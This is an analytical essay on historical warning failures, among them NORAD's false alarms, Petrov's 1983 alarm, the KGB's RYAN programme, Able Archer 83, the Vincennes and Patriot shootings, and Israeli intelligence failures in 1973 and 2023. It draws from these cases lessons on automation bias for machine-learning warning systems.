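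The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending the other command posts a blank attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, so the warnings reported 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no attack, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

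On 6 June, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. SAC's crews restarted their engines. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD afterwards added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using blank warnings as test messages. According to the military talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC also changed its rule so that it would ready its bombers only after NORAD reported medium or high confidence, or the sensors themselves indicated an attack.

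One of these alarms nearly reached the President. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

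The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979 and, like Gates, attributes the false alarm to an exercise tape. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places it on 3 June 1980. The hour and the missile counts fit June better. SAC's screens showed 200 and 2,020 missiles in June, whereas the National Security Archive gives 1,400 for November. Whichever date is right, the national security adviser was more ready to believe the attack was real than the duty officers were. He had only Odom's word to rely on, while they could see that the sensors had detected no missiles.

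Brown told Carter that other malfunctions would probably cause false alerts, but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this was too optimistic. In a serious crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, the same false data might have led nervous officials to launch bombers or worse. Officials also preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the design of the system.

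Sagan's criticism is hard to dismiss, because none of these alarms came during a severe crisis. The sensors also remained intact, so officers could check bad data against good data. Officers also had plenty of practice rejecting alarms. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and no attack followed. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same crews would have coped with a real attack that began amid stray data. Brown similarly feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one.

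Odom drew a different lesson from history, using the outbreak of war in 1914 to argue for waiting. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he likened America's nuclear war plan to the German and Russian war plans of that year, which nobody could reverse once they had begun and which served no country's aims. He wanted the United States to be able to absorb a very large attack and respond when the President chose, instead of in the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide.

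### Petrov and the five missiles

A sensor error caused the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system's computer reported one missile launch from an American missile field, and soon afterwards four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack. The radars later detected nothing, and investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes.

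Petrov said in later interviews that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Soviet officers expected an American first strike to be massive, because a small one would leave most Soviet missiles free to retaliate. Five missiles were therefore much easier to explain as a fault than as an attack. Doctrine helped Petrov read the warning correctly, even though the system rated it as highly reliable and the political situation made an attack seem more likely than usual.

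How much it helped is less certain. Petrov also said that the satellite system was new and he did not trust it, that operators could not see the missiles in the satellite's visual images, and that his decision was partly a guess. He described his confidence at the time as about 50-50. General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces and first revealed the incident in the 1990s, confirmed the false alarm and approved of Petrov's actions, but he was much less able to confirm Petrov's reasons. Petrov was explaining a good decision years later to admiring interviewers, and he may have made it sound more orderly than it was.

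Some retellings also exaggerate Petrov's power, since he had no authority to launch anything. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that Moscow would never have decided on a nuclear strike from one source of data, without confirmation from radars and other intelligence. The Russian government had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is plausible. Petrov may have spared his leaders a frightening few minutes rather than prevented a certain war. This still mattered, because those leaders were unusually afraid of a surprise attack.

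His test also depends on what kind of attack the adversary would choose. It would have failed at NORAD in 1979, where the false attack was enormous because it came from a test scenario that was written to look like the expected attack. It would be dangerous, too, if an enemy really began with a few missiles aimed at leaders or command posts.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

Russian officers had to consider that possibility on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket, whose speed and climb resembled those of a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners had long worried that an attack might open with a single warhead exploding high above the country to blind its radars, so under their doctrine the sight of only one missile did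 not rule out an attack.

Norway had notified Russia and other countries of the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that connects a Russian president to his commanders, for the first time. Within minutes, continued radar tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

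The radar correctly detected a rocket, but the rocket was misinterpreted, and the best evidence of what it meant was in a letter sitting in an office. NORAD had faced a similar problem on 15 March 1980, when Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise and one of them appeared to threaten the United States.

Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that the 1995 alarm brought the world close to war. Relations with the West were good, which made an attack very unlikely, and Yeltsin had reasons to appear firmly in command while his army was struggling in Chechnya. His statement is reasonable evidence that the alarm reached him, but not that he considered launching.

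### RYAN and the memory of 1941

RYAN was a different kind of warning system, meant to detect a Western decision to go to war before any missile was launched. Its name comes from the Russian for nuclear missile attack. From 1981, the "main objective" of the KGB, the Soviet security service, was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", as its chairman, Yuri Andropov, put it in a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018).

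For Soviet leaders, the obvious example of missed preparations for an attack was the German invasion of 22 June 1941. Germany attacked by surprise with more than three million men and reached the outskirts of Moscow within months. About 27 million Soviet people died in the war. Andropov and most of his colleagues had lived through it as young officials. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister in 1983, had taken charge of Soviet arms production two weeks before the invasion.

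The comparison had some merit. The United States was about to place missiles in West Germany that Soviet officials feared could hit command posts near Moscow within about ten minutes, and President Reagan was calling the Soviet Union an evil empire. But the comparison also carried assumptions that Soviet leaders had less reason to accept: that the adversary wanted a war, that he would hide his preparations behind peaceful talk, and that being caught by surprise was the unforgivable mistake. Hitler had wanted a war, but an American president in 1983 had to expect that thousands of Soviet warheads would survive an American attack and destroy his own country.

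Soviet leaders also responded to the memory of 1941 by using RYAN to collect more evidence, although Stalin had not lacked evidence. His spies, his border troops and foreign governments had told him of the German build-up, and he dismissed many of their warnings as a British attempt to drag him into the war. His failure was of the kind Betts described, in which a leader will not accept the evidence he has.

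### The list of indicators

The KGB ordered its officers in Western capitals to watch for specific signs of war preparations and report on them regularly. Many of the details come from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence and later published some of the instructions. East German files contain a longer list of 292 indicators. Some were sensible, such as changes in the readiness of nuclear forces. Others required officers to look for traces in ordinary life of a secret decision to go to war.

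| What officers had to watch | What Moscow feared it meant | A peaceful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on late at the defence ministry | Staff were planning an attack | A budget deadline, or cleaners |
| More blood donation, or higher prices for blood | Hospitals were preparing for casualties | A routine appeal; British donors received no payment |
| Mass slaughter of cattle and storage of meat | The government was stockpiling food | A fall in cattle prices |
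| Unusual movements of officials and their families | Leaders were leaving the cities | School holidays |

A government would do some of these things before a nuclear war, but governments and farmers also do them at other times, so each sign is very weak evidence of an attack. An officer needs to know how often the lights are on in a normal month, and nobody can learn that from one alarming week.

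Many of the signs have common causes. A political crisis or a military exercise keeps officials at their desks, moves commanders around and changes radio traffic at the same time. Suppose each of ten signs is one and a half times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary day. By Bayes' rule, all ten together would multiply the odds of attack by almost 58 if they were independent, but by only 1.5 if a single exercise had caused them all. A list that treats each sign as separate evidence can therefore lead its readers to overestimate the odds of attack.

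According to Gordievsky, the reporting rules made this worse because officers in London had to report alarming signs even if they did not believe that an attack was coming. Many thought the exercise was foolish. But an officer who reported nothing risked looking lazy, and one who questioned the premise would have been contradicting Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, also did the work despite thinking it was a waste of time.

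The reports therefore mixed what officers had seen with what they thought headquarters wanted to know. A reader in Moscow could not easily separate the two, because his own rules discouraged officers from reporting the doubts that would have helped him most. Twenty reports from twenty embassies looked like broad agreement, even though they all resulted from one instruction from Moscow.

This account relies heavily on Gordievsky, who was well placed to know what London received but saw less of how leaders in Moscow used it. Wolf's recollections and the East German files support him on the scale of the effort, but they do not show how often a particular report about lit windows changed anyone's mind in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee.

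### The computer that scored Soviet strength

RYAN also included a KGB computer model, which used more than 40,000 weighted elements to judge the balance between the Soviet Union and the United States and to identify unstable political situations. The main source on it is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed American intelligence for the White House. The United States partly declassified the review in 2015. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped* quotes the board's finding that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the war scare.

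The model's elements covered military, economic and political strength. Many reportedly came from factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. By the usual account, Soviet leaders thought themselves safe at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45, and they would have regarded anything below 40 as dangerous inferiority. American intelligence got these figures from Soviet sources, and no outsider has been able to examine the program or its weights.

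The score measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. Soviet doctrine connected the two. Soviet theorists taught that the "correlation of forces", meaning the overall balance of military, economic and political power, restrained the West from using force, so an attack became more likely if the balance moved against Moscow. By that reasoning, a stagnant Soviet economy could raise the assessed danger of an attack even in a year when no one in Washington had thought about war.

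The economy was falling behind, so the model may have been fairly accurate about the trend and still misleading. A government with 45 percent of its rival's strength can deter an attack if its submarines would survive one. The comparison with the Second World War obscured this, because factories and steel, which had been vital in a war that lasted years, would matter much less in one that might end within hours.

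The score may also have made an old fear more credible. An official who said that 1983 felt like 1941 would be offering an opinion. If a computer model with 40,000 elements, many of them drawn from that war, produced a falling score, he could cite it as independent confirmation, even though it rested on much the same comparison. There is no good evidence of how individual Politburo members used the score or how much the embassy reports contributed to it, so it is safer to say that the model could reinforce their fear than that it created it.

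### How near Able Archer 83 came to war

In November 1983, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer 83, in which staffs practised moving from conventional war to the use of nuclear weapons. The exercise included new procedures for releasing the weapons, with consultations involving staff in Washington and London. Participants also sometimes referred to B-52 bomber flights as nuclear "strikes". The National Security Archive points out that these features matched official Soviet indicators of preparations for a nuclear attack. A realistic rehearsal for nuclear war has to resemble the preparations for one. Soviet planners knew this and feared that the West would use an exercise as cover for a real attack.

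The advisory board found that Soviet forces raised their readiness in response to the exercise, and The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* notes that they lowered it again when the exercise ended. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes a later account by Leonard Perroots, who was the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe at the time. He wrote that a halt in Soviet military flying "could always be explained". On 9 November, a week into the halt, satellite photographs showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert at a base in East Germany. Perroots nevertheless advised against raising the alert of American forces. A higher American alert would have matched another of the signs of attack that Soviet officers were watching for.

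The advisory board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015) regards the board's review as proof that the war scare was real. It has published supporting Soviet documents, including Politburo-level warnings in the autumn of 1983 about the risk of war from NATO exercises. Its researchers acknowledge that Soviet officials feared a first strike only "to varying degrees".

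A special American intelligence estimate concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war, and that their alarm was largely meant to influence Western opinion. The National Security Archive reports that some historians have since complained that writers on the war scare keep citing one another and "the same scanty evidence". Simon Miles, one of the sceptics, argues that the Warsaw Pact's spies understood NATO's Able Archer 83 well enough to know that it was an exercise. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent inside NATO headquarters, said afterwards that he had told his superiors that no attack was coming.

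The two sides are partly answering different questions. The documents give good support to the claim that some senior Soviet officials feared an attack, but much weaker support to the claim that they came close to launching one. A frightened government would have put its aircraft in East Germany on alert, but so would a careful one that took precautions whenever NATO held a large exercise. No published record shows the Politburo considering a strike of its own that week. The advisory board had wide access to American secrets, but it had to infer what Soviet leaders were thinking, and it gave considerable weight to Gordievsky.

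When Reagan read the American intelligence reports, his reaction to a "rather stunning array of indicators" of Soviet fear was that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" (National Security Archive, 2013). He wanted to talk to the Soviet leaders in person. His intelligence agencies were still divided over whether the fear was real, but a conversation was worth having either way.

### Which lessons apply to machine learning

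American officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980 because they could compare what their computers showed with data that reached them separately. If a machine-learning system merges satellite and radar data into one scored alert, and the crew sees only that alert, they cannot make that comparison.

Crews have less reason to expect an AI system's errors to look strange. The faulty chip of June 1980 produced random numbers that differed between command posts, but a model that misclassified sunlight as a rocket plume could send every post the same believable track with a high confidence score. Petrov's alarm and the simulated attack of 1979, which was designed to be convincing, are closer parallels. AI errors may also be harder to fix. Engineers could replace the chip and move NORAD's tests to a separate computer, but retraining a model to remove one error may cause others, so developers need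 new tests to check for them.

RYAN's experts chose the weights by hand, whereas a machine-learning system would learn them from data. For nuclear attack, those data would have to come from simulations or from wars like that of 1941. Software could also sift far more signs than embassy officers did, which would make it harder to notice when several signs had the same cause. And if lower-ranking staff still had to report alarming signs that they did not believe, the system would learn from reports that left out their doubts.

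Every alarm in these cases was false, so an officer who dismissed them all without checking would have been right each time. The cases therefore cannot show whether officers who are good at rejecting false alarms would also accept a true one.

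## Air-defence crews who misread or over-trusted their systems

Nobody fired during the nuclear false alarms, but air-defence crews, who also have only minutes to judge a warning, have the authority to shoot. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner that they had reported as a diving fighter, although their computer correctly showed it climbing. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their system had misclassified. The evidence that the 2003 crews followed a faulty system is stronger than the evidence that the 1988 crew ignored a reliable one, though writers often describe the two cases in these terms.

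### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airliners and the Iranian air force. The ship shot down the airliner, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

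| Time (GMT) | Distance and altitude in the Aegis data | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military signal and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
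| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, an operator starts to report falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Rogers heard of a possible air threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment around the control room. His staff told him that an F-14 was ignoring warnings and descending towards the ship at increasing speed, but the aircraft was an Airbus climbing normally inside its air corridor.

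### What Aegis showed about the aircraft

The Aegis data showed throughout that the aircraft was ascending, but the system did not identify it as an airliner. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), states that Aegis worked correctly and "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft ascending from launch". It is right about the ascent but wrong about the identification. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was a matter for human judgement.

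The Aegis data contained one important clue to the aircraft's identity, its transponder code. A transponder is a radio that answers an electronic query with a code, and armed forces use these replies to tell friend from foe (IFF). Flight 655 replied in Mode III with 6760, the code the control tower had assigned it. The reply was consistent with an airliner, but military aircraft use Mode III too, and Fogarty called it the least reliable mode for identification. American ships had seen Iranian military aircraft use every mode and sometimes follow civilian routes.

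People assigned the labels in the system. Standing orders required the crew to mark every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy", and an operator later added the tag "F-14" on the large display.

That tag followed a confusing signal. The identification supervisor had a separate device for reading transponder replies, and it briefly showed Mode II with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis never attached this code to Flight 655. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and then kept the device on the same setting for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the device was still reading replies from around the airport. A military aircraft on the ground had probably answered, and the weather that day let radio signals travel unusually far.

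The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives the same explanation and adds that a sailor checked the published flight schedule but did not find Flight 655. The control room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and the flight was late.

The crew believed a stray reading from one machine that another machine did not support, rather than overruling a correct identification. If Rogers had relied only on the Aegis data, he would have seen an unidentified aircraft climbing towards him with a transponder code that proved little. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired then.

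### Why the crew reported a descent

The false reports of falling altitude came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose own console would have shown the altitude rising. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure he was tracking an attacking F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. His earlier behaviour gives this some support. After the report of a Mode II signal, he queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but he still believed it was an F-14.

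The coordinator's reports reached Captain Rogers through his air-warfare adviser, who had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not check it. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently.

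Scenario fulfilment is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator may have confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or that he reported only the range and his listeners took it for altitude. Several crew members recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but Fogarty traced one of these recollections to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea. His list of the circuits the ship taped does not include the internal one that carried the coordinator's reports. Someone probably reported a descent before Rogers fired, since several witnesses said so, but the exact words and timing are uncertain.

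The crew had good reasons to fear an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark by mistake in 1987. The most serious threat listed in standing orders was a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. That was a possible tactic, but an officer who takes the warning literally can no longer treat normal behaviour as evidence that an aircraft is harmless.

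The crew also put too much weight on Flight 655's failure to answer any of the radio warnings. Silence is strong evidence of an attacker only if airliners usually reply. The briefing for newly arrived ships said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

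The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft without Aegis. Two men on board took it for a commercial flight, and the captain judged it no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals. Rogers had the same information but discounted it because an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The captain of Sides had an easier decision, because his ship was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Still, a crew could reach the right answer from the information available that morning.

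Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the decision, and argued that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft much as he treated an F-14. Crowe had a personal stake in the question. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor, repeating the crew's mistake after it had passed up the chain of command.

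### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. Patriot had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, so the battery's crew thought they were the target. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the Tornado was about a minute's flying time away.

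The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's transponder had failed, but FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the plane's crew thought it was working. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, the Patriot crew queried the plane, got no response, and fired after the plane had met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending quickly to land because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

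Broad criteria make a battery less likely to miss a real missile but cause more false alarms. They might suit a battery under attack from an unknown enemy, but in Iraq most aircraft in the sky were friendly. Suppose friendly aircraft pass Patriot radars 20,000 times during a war, and the system misclassifies one in 10,000. It would be right 99.99 percent of the time and still label two friendly aircraft as missiles. The Tornado crew's silence gave the Patriot crew little reason to doubt the label, because a real missile would not have replied either.

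The British inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement, which were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft once Patriot had misclassified it. FlightGlobal lists firing doctrine and training as further factors, and says that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which meant that it was operating without its usual links to other units. The crew, not the computer, launched the missile, but they had less chance than usual to learn from someone else that a Tornado was on its way home.

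On 2 April, a Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. Less is publicly known about this case. The AI Incident Database's summary, shown beside The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), says the system misclassified the plane and that the pilot died "upon approval to fire". If this is right, human approval did not prevent the mistake.

US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had acted in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew showed automation bias, but they were also doing what the Army had told them to do, so the shooting can be explained without assuming that any one of them trusted computers unusually.

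### How the Army and Navy came to rely on machines differently

The CSET study compares Aegis with Patriot because the two systems offer similar levels of automation. Operators can identify aircraft themselves or let the computer do it. The computer can also select targets for a person to approve, or fire automatically unless someone stops it. The Army and Navy chose to use these options differently.

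Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to react. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it, although critics have long disputed how many Iraqi missiles it destroyed. Training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and Kahn and colleagues at CSET argue that crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and an operator approved firing at a misidentified aircraft.

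The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to the CSET study, the board blamed a series of human and machine failures and found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews after the shootings, argued that the Army had automated the system without thinking enough about the operators' role or training them well enough for it.

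The Navy gave people more of the work of identifying aircraft. Several trained sailors take part even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the human, and use the Vincennes to show that this approach can also fail.

One military could produce both habits because each service adapted to the threat that worried it most. Army crews prepared for ballistic missiles, which are so fast that a person who stops to question the computer may be too late. The Navy put more responsibility on its watch teams, so an officer on the Vincennes could think it natural to trust an experienced colleague over a number on a screen. A habit that works against the expected threat can fail when the crew is tracking an airliner or a Tornado.

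But the comparison rests on a few accidents 15 years apart. Nobody has counted how often crews in each service correctly accepted or rejected what their systems showed, so we cannot say which approach is safer. The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes shooting, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. The Vincennes is also a poor example of distrust, because Fogarty's findings do not mention anyone who saw that the aircraft was climbing and decided that Aegis must be wrong. The adviser relied on his colleagues' reports instead of checking Aegis himself.

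The Navy manual also told sailors to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF reply. A crew that followed this rule might well have fired on the Tornado too, even if it was sceptical of the machine.

### Interface, rules and training

The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, an officer had to compare successive numbers on a smaller readout. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, Crowe suggested that the large screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty also recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the transponder device follow the selected aircraft automatically, a change that would have removed the likely cause of the false F-14 identification.

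Training and staffing made it less likely that anyone would catch the errors. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced man to coordinate the air team. Crist thought this removed a check on the team's reports. The data tapes show that the coordinator struggled badly with his console. Another operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request radar guidance for the missiles, while the coordinator failed to complete the authorisation. The officer beside Rogers also had to handle radio reports to headquarters about both the air and sea battles.

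Individual bias still mattered despite these weaknesses. The coordinator had seen a second query return only Mode III, and the adviser could have checked the altitude at a glance. A better display would have made both mistakes easier to catch, though officers who expected an attack might still have explained away the fact that what they took to be an F-14 was climbing.

Individual bias explains less of the Tornado shooting. The crew had a label from the computer, no reply from the aircraft, about a minute to act and rules that allowed them to fire. A less trusting crew might have helped, but they would have had the same broad criteria and no better information about what was coming towards them.

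## Warnings discounted before the attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023

Israeli intelligence had evidence of a coming attack before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and again before Hamas, the armed Islamist group that ruled Gaza, attacked on 7 October 2023. Both times, senior officers mistook the evidence for something less serious. In the nuclear false alarms and the air-defence shootings, by contrast, officers had to judge threats that turned out not to exist.

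### The "conception" of 1973

The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the 1973 war, put much of the blame on a theory that Israelis called "the conception". According to the theory, Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Egypt's air force could not do this, so Israeli military intelligence thought war unlikely.

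By October 1973 the theory was out of date. President Sadat of Egypt had settled for a limited war, in which his troops would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the cover of their anti-aircraft missiles. He didn't need new bombers that could reach Israeli airfields for that, so their absence was no longer good evidence that Egypt wouldn't attack.

Analysts also had innocent explanations for the military build-ups they saw. They took Egypt's massing of troops, though unprecedented in scale, for an exercise like those of earlier years, and Syria's build-up for a defensive deployment. On 1 and 3 October a lieutenant in Southern Command gave his superior papers on Egypt's preparations for war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. The news agency JTA reports that on 4 October an Egyptian agent told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt would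 use an exercise to launch a surprise attack. This undercut the exercise explanation, but the Mossad's chief heard it by telephone late at night and, his deputy testified, was too sleepy to understand it. On 5 October military intelligence still rated the probability of war as "low" or even lower.

Its director, Eliyahu Zeira, had promised the army enough warning to call up the reserves. The commission found no grounds for such a promise, but the army had relied on it and had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. When Syria attacked, 177 Israeli tanks on the Golan Heights faced 1,400 Syrian tanks, according to the Center for Israel Education (2014). An army that depends on warning loses more when a warning fails to come, so it should mobilise on weaker evidence than other armies. Israel's commanders waited for stronger evidence because they were confident it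 would come.

Zeira had some reason for his confidence, because the army had raised its readiness against his advice in the spring of 1973 and no war came. But the commission also found that he had failed to use other means of collecting information. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph later argued that these were listening devices in Egypt, and that Zeira let his superiors think they were switched on. If he is right, the army's leaders were reassured by the lack of warnings from devices that were off.

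### The belief that Hamas was deterred

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies broke through the Gaza border fence in 114 places, according to JNS, a news agency that covers Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took around 250 hostages. In February 2025, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published a summary of its first findings. In a passage quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the IDF acknowledged having assumed that "Hamas was neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Intelligence officials thought the group cared more about governing Gaza. As in 1973, the military expected ample warning if that changed, according to SBS's *'Complete failure'*.

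This belief limited the attacks that officers prepared for. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that Southern Command's worst-case scenario was about 70 infiltrators entering from two places, but some 5,000 came. Another account puts the worst case at six to eight crossing points, but still only several dozen attackers. Senior officers considered Hamas's rockets the main danger from Gaza and devoted most intelligence resources to them.

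Nobody had to defend the belief as formal doctrine, because Israel had never adopted an official national security concept, a failure the State Comptroller of Israel (2025) criticised. A written doctrine can be as rigid as an unwritten one, but critics can at least point to the sentence they think is wrong.

### The captured plan and the people who took it seriously

Israeli intelligence obtained an outline of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and a much more detailed version in May 2022. The IDF called the plan "Jericho Wall". Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it was a framework for building up Hamas's forces, not an operation to expect soon. That reading was defensible, since armed forces write many plans they never carry out. But Hamas also held exercises in which fighters practised taking over Israeli communities and bases.

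The IDF's Operations Directorate discussed Jericho Wall only twice in 2022. That November, a Southern Command document of roughly 60 pages devoted one page to a large above-ground assault and called it a "raid" rather than an "invasion". Some senior officers who read the plan in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had found the core of it in 2018, so they could not tell how long Hamas had been working on it. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff from January 2023, said he first heard of the plan after the attack.

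Accounts differ on how many people raised concerns. According to testimony that Ynet describes, only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. IDA, an American defence research institute, writes that many working-level analysts and soldiers watching the border cameras correctly reported that Hamas was preparing a large attack. One of the IDF's own inquiries had concluded that nobody saw any sign of the event, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". This may mean only that nobody knew the date. Otherwise, it is hard to reconcile with the IDF's decision in October 2026 to honour a signals intelligence warrant officer for her warnings, which Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7*.

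In the weeks before the 2023 attack, the IDF set up "red teams" to question the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred, although military intelligence already had a devil's advocate unit. At the end of September, the teams largely agreed with that view. Their further conclusions were due in November.

### The signs of the last night

Hamas fighters disappeared into tunnels on the night of 6 October 2023, and Israeli intelligence picked up more signs of preparations to launch rockets. Someone in Gaza also activated Israeli SIM cards, which would let fighters use their phones inside Israel. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, noticed 45 of these activations but discounted them because it had seen similar activity a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2025). It still issued an alert at 3:03 a.m. Zitun reports that the Shin Bet passed information to military intelligence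 in WhatsApp messages, but that nobody escalated it properly.

A previous false alarm was a weak reason to dismiss the SIM cards. Suppose such activity occurs before every attack and on one ordinary night a year. It is then 365 times as likely on the night of an attack as on an ordinary night, a likelihood ratio of 365. An officer who had put the chance of an attack that night at 1 in 10,000 should have raised it to about 3.5 percent, which would be enough to justify waking the troops on the border but not bombing Gaza.

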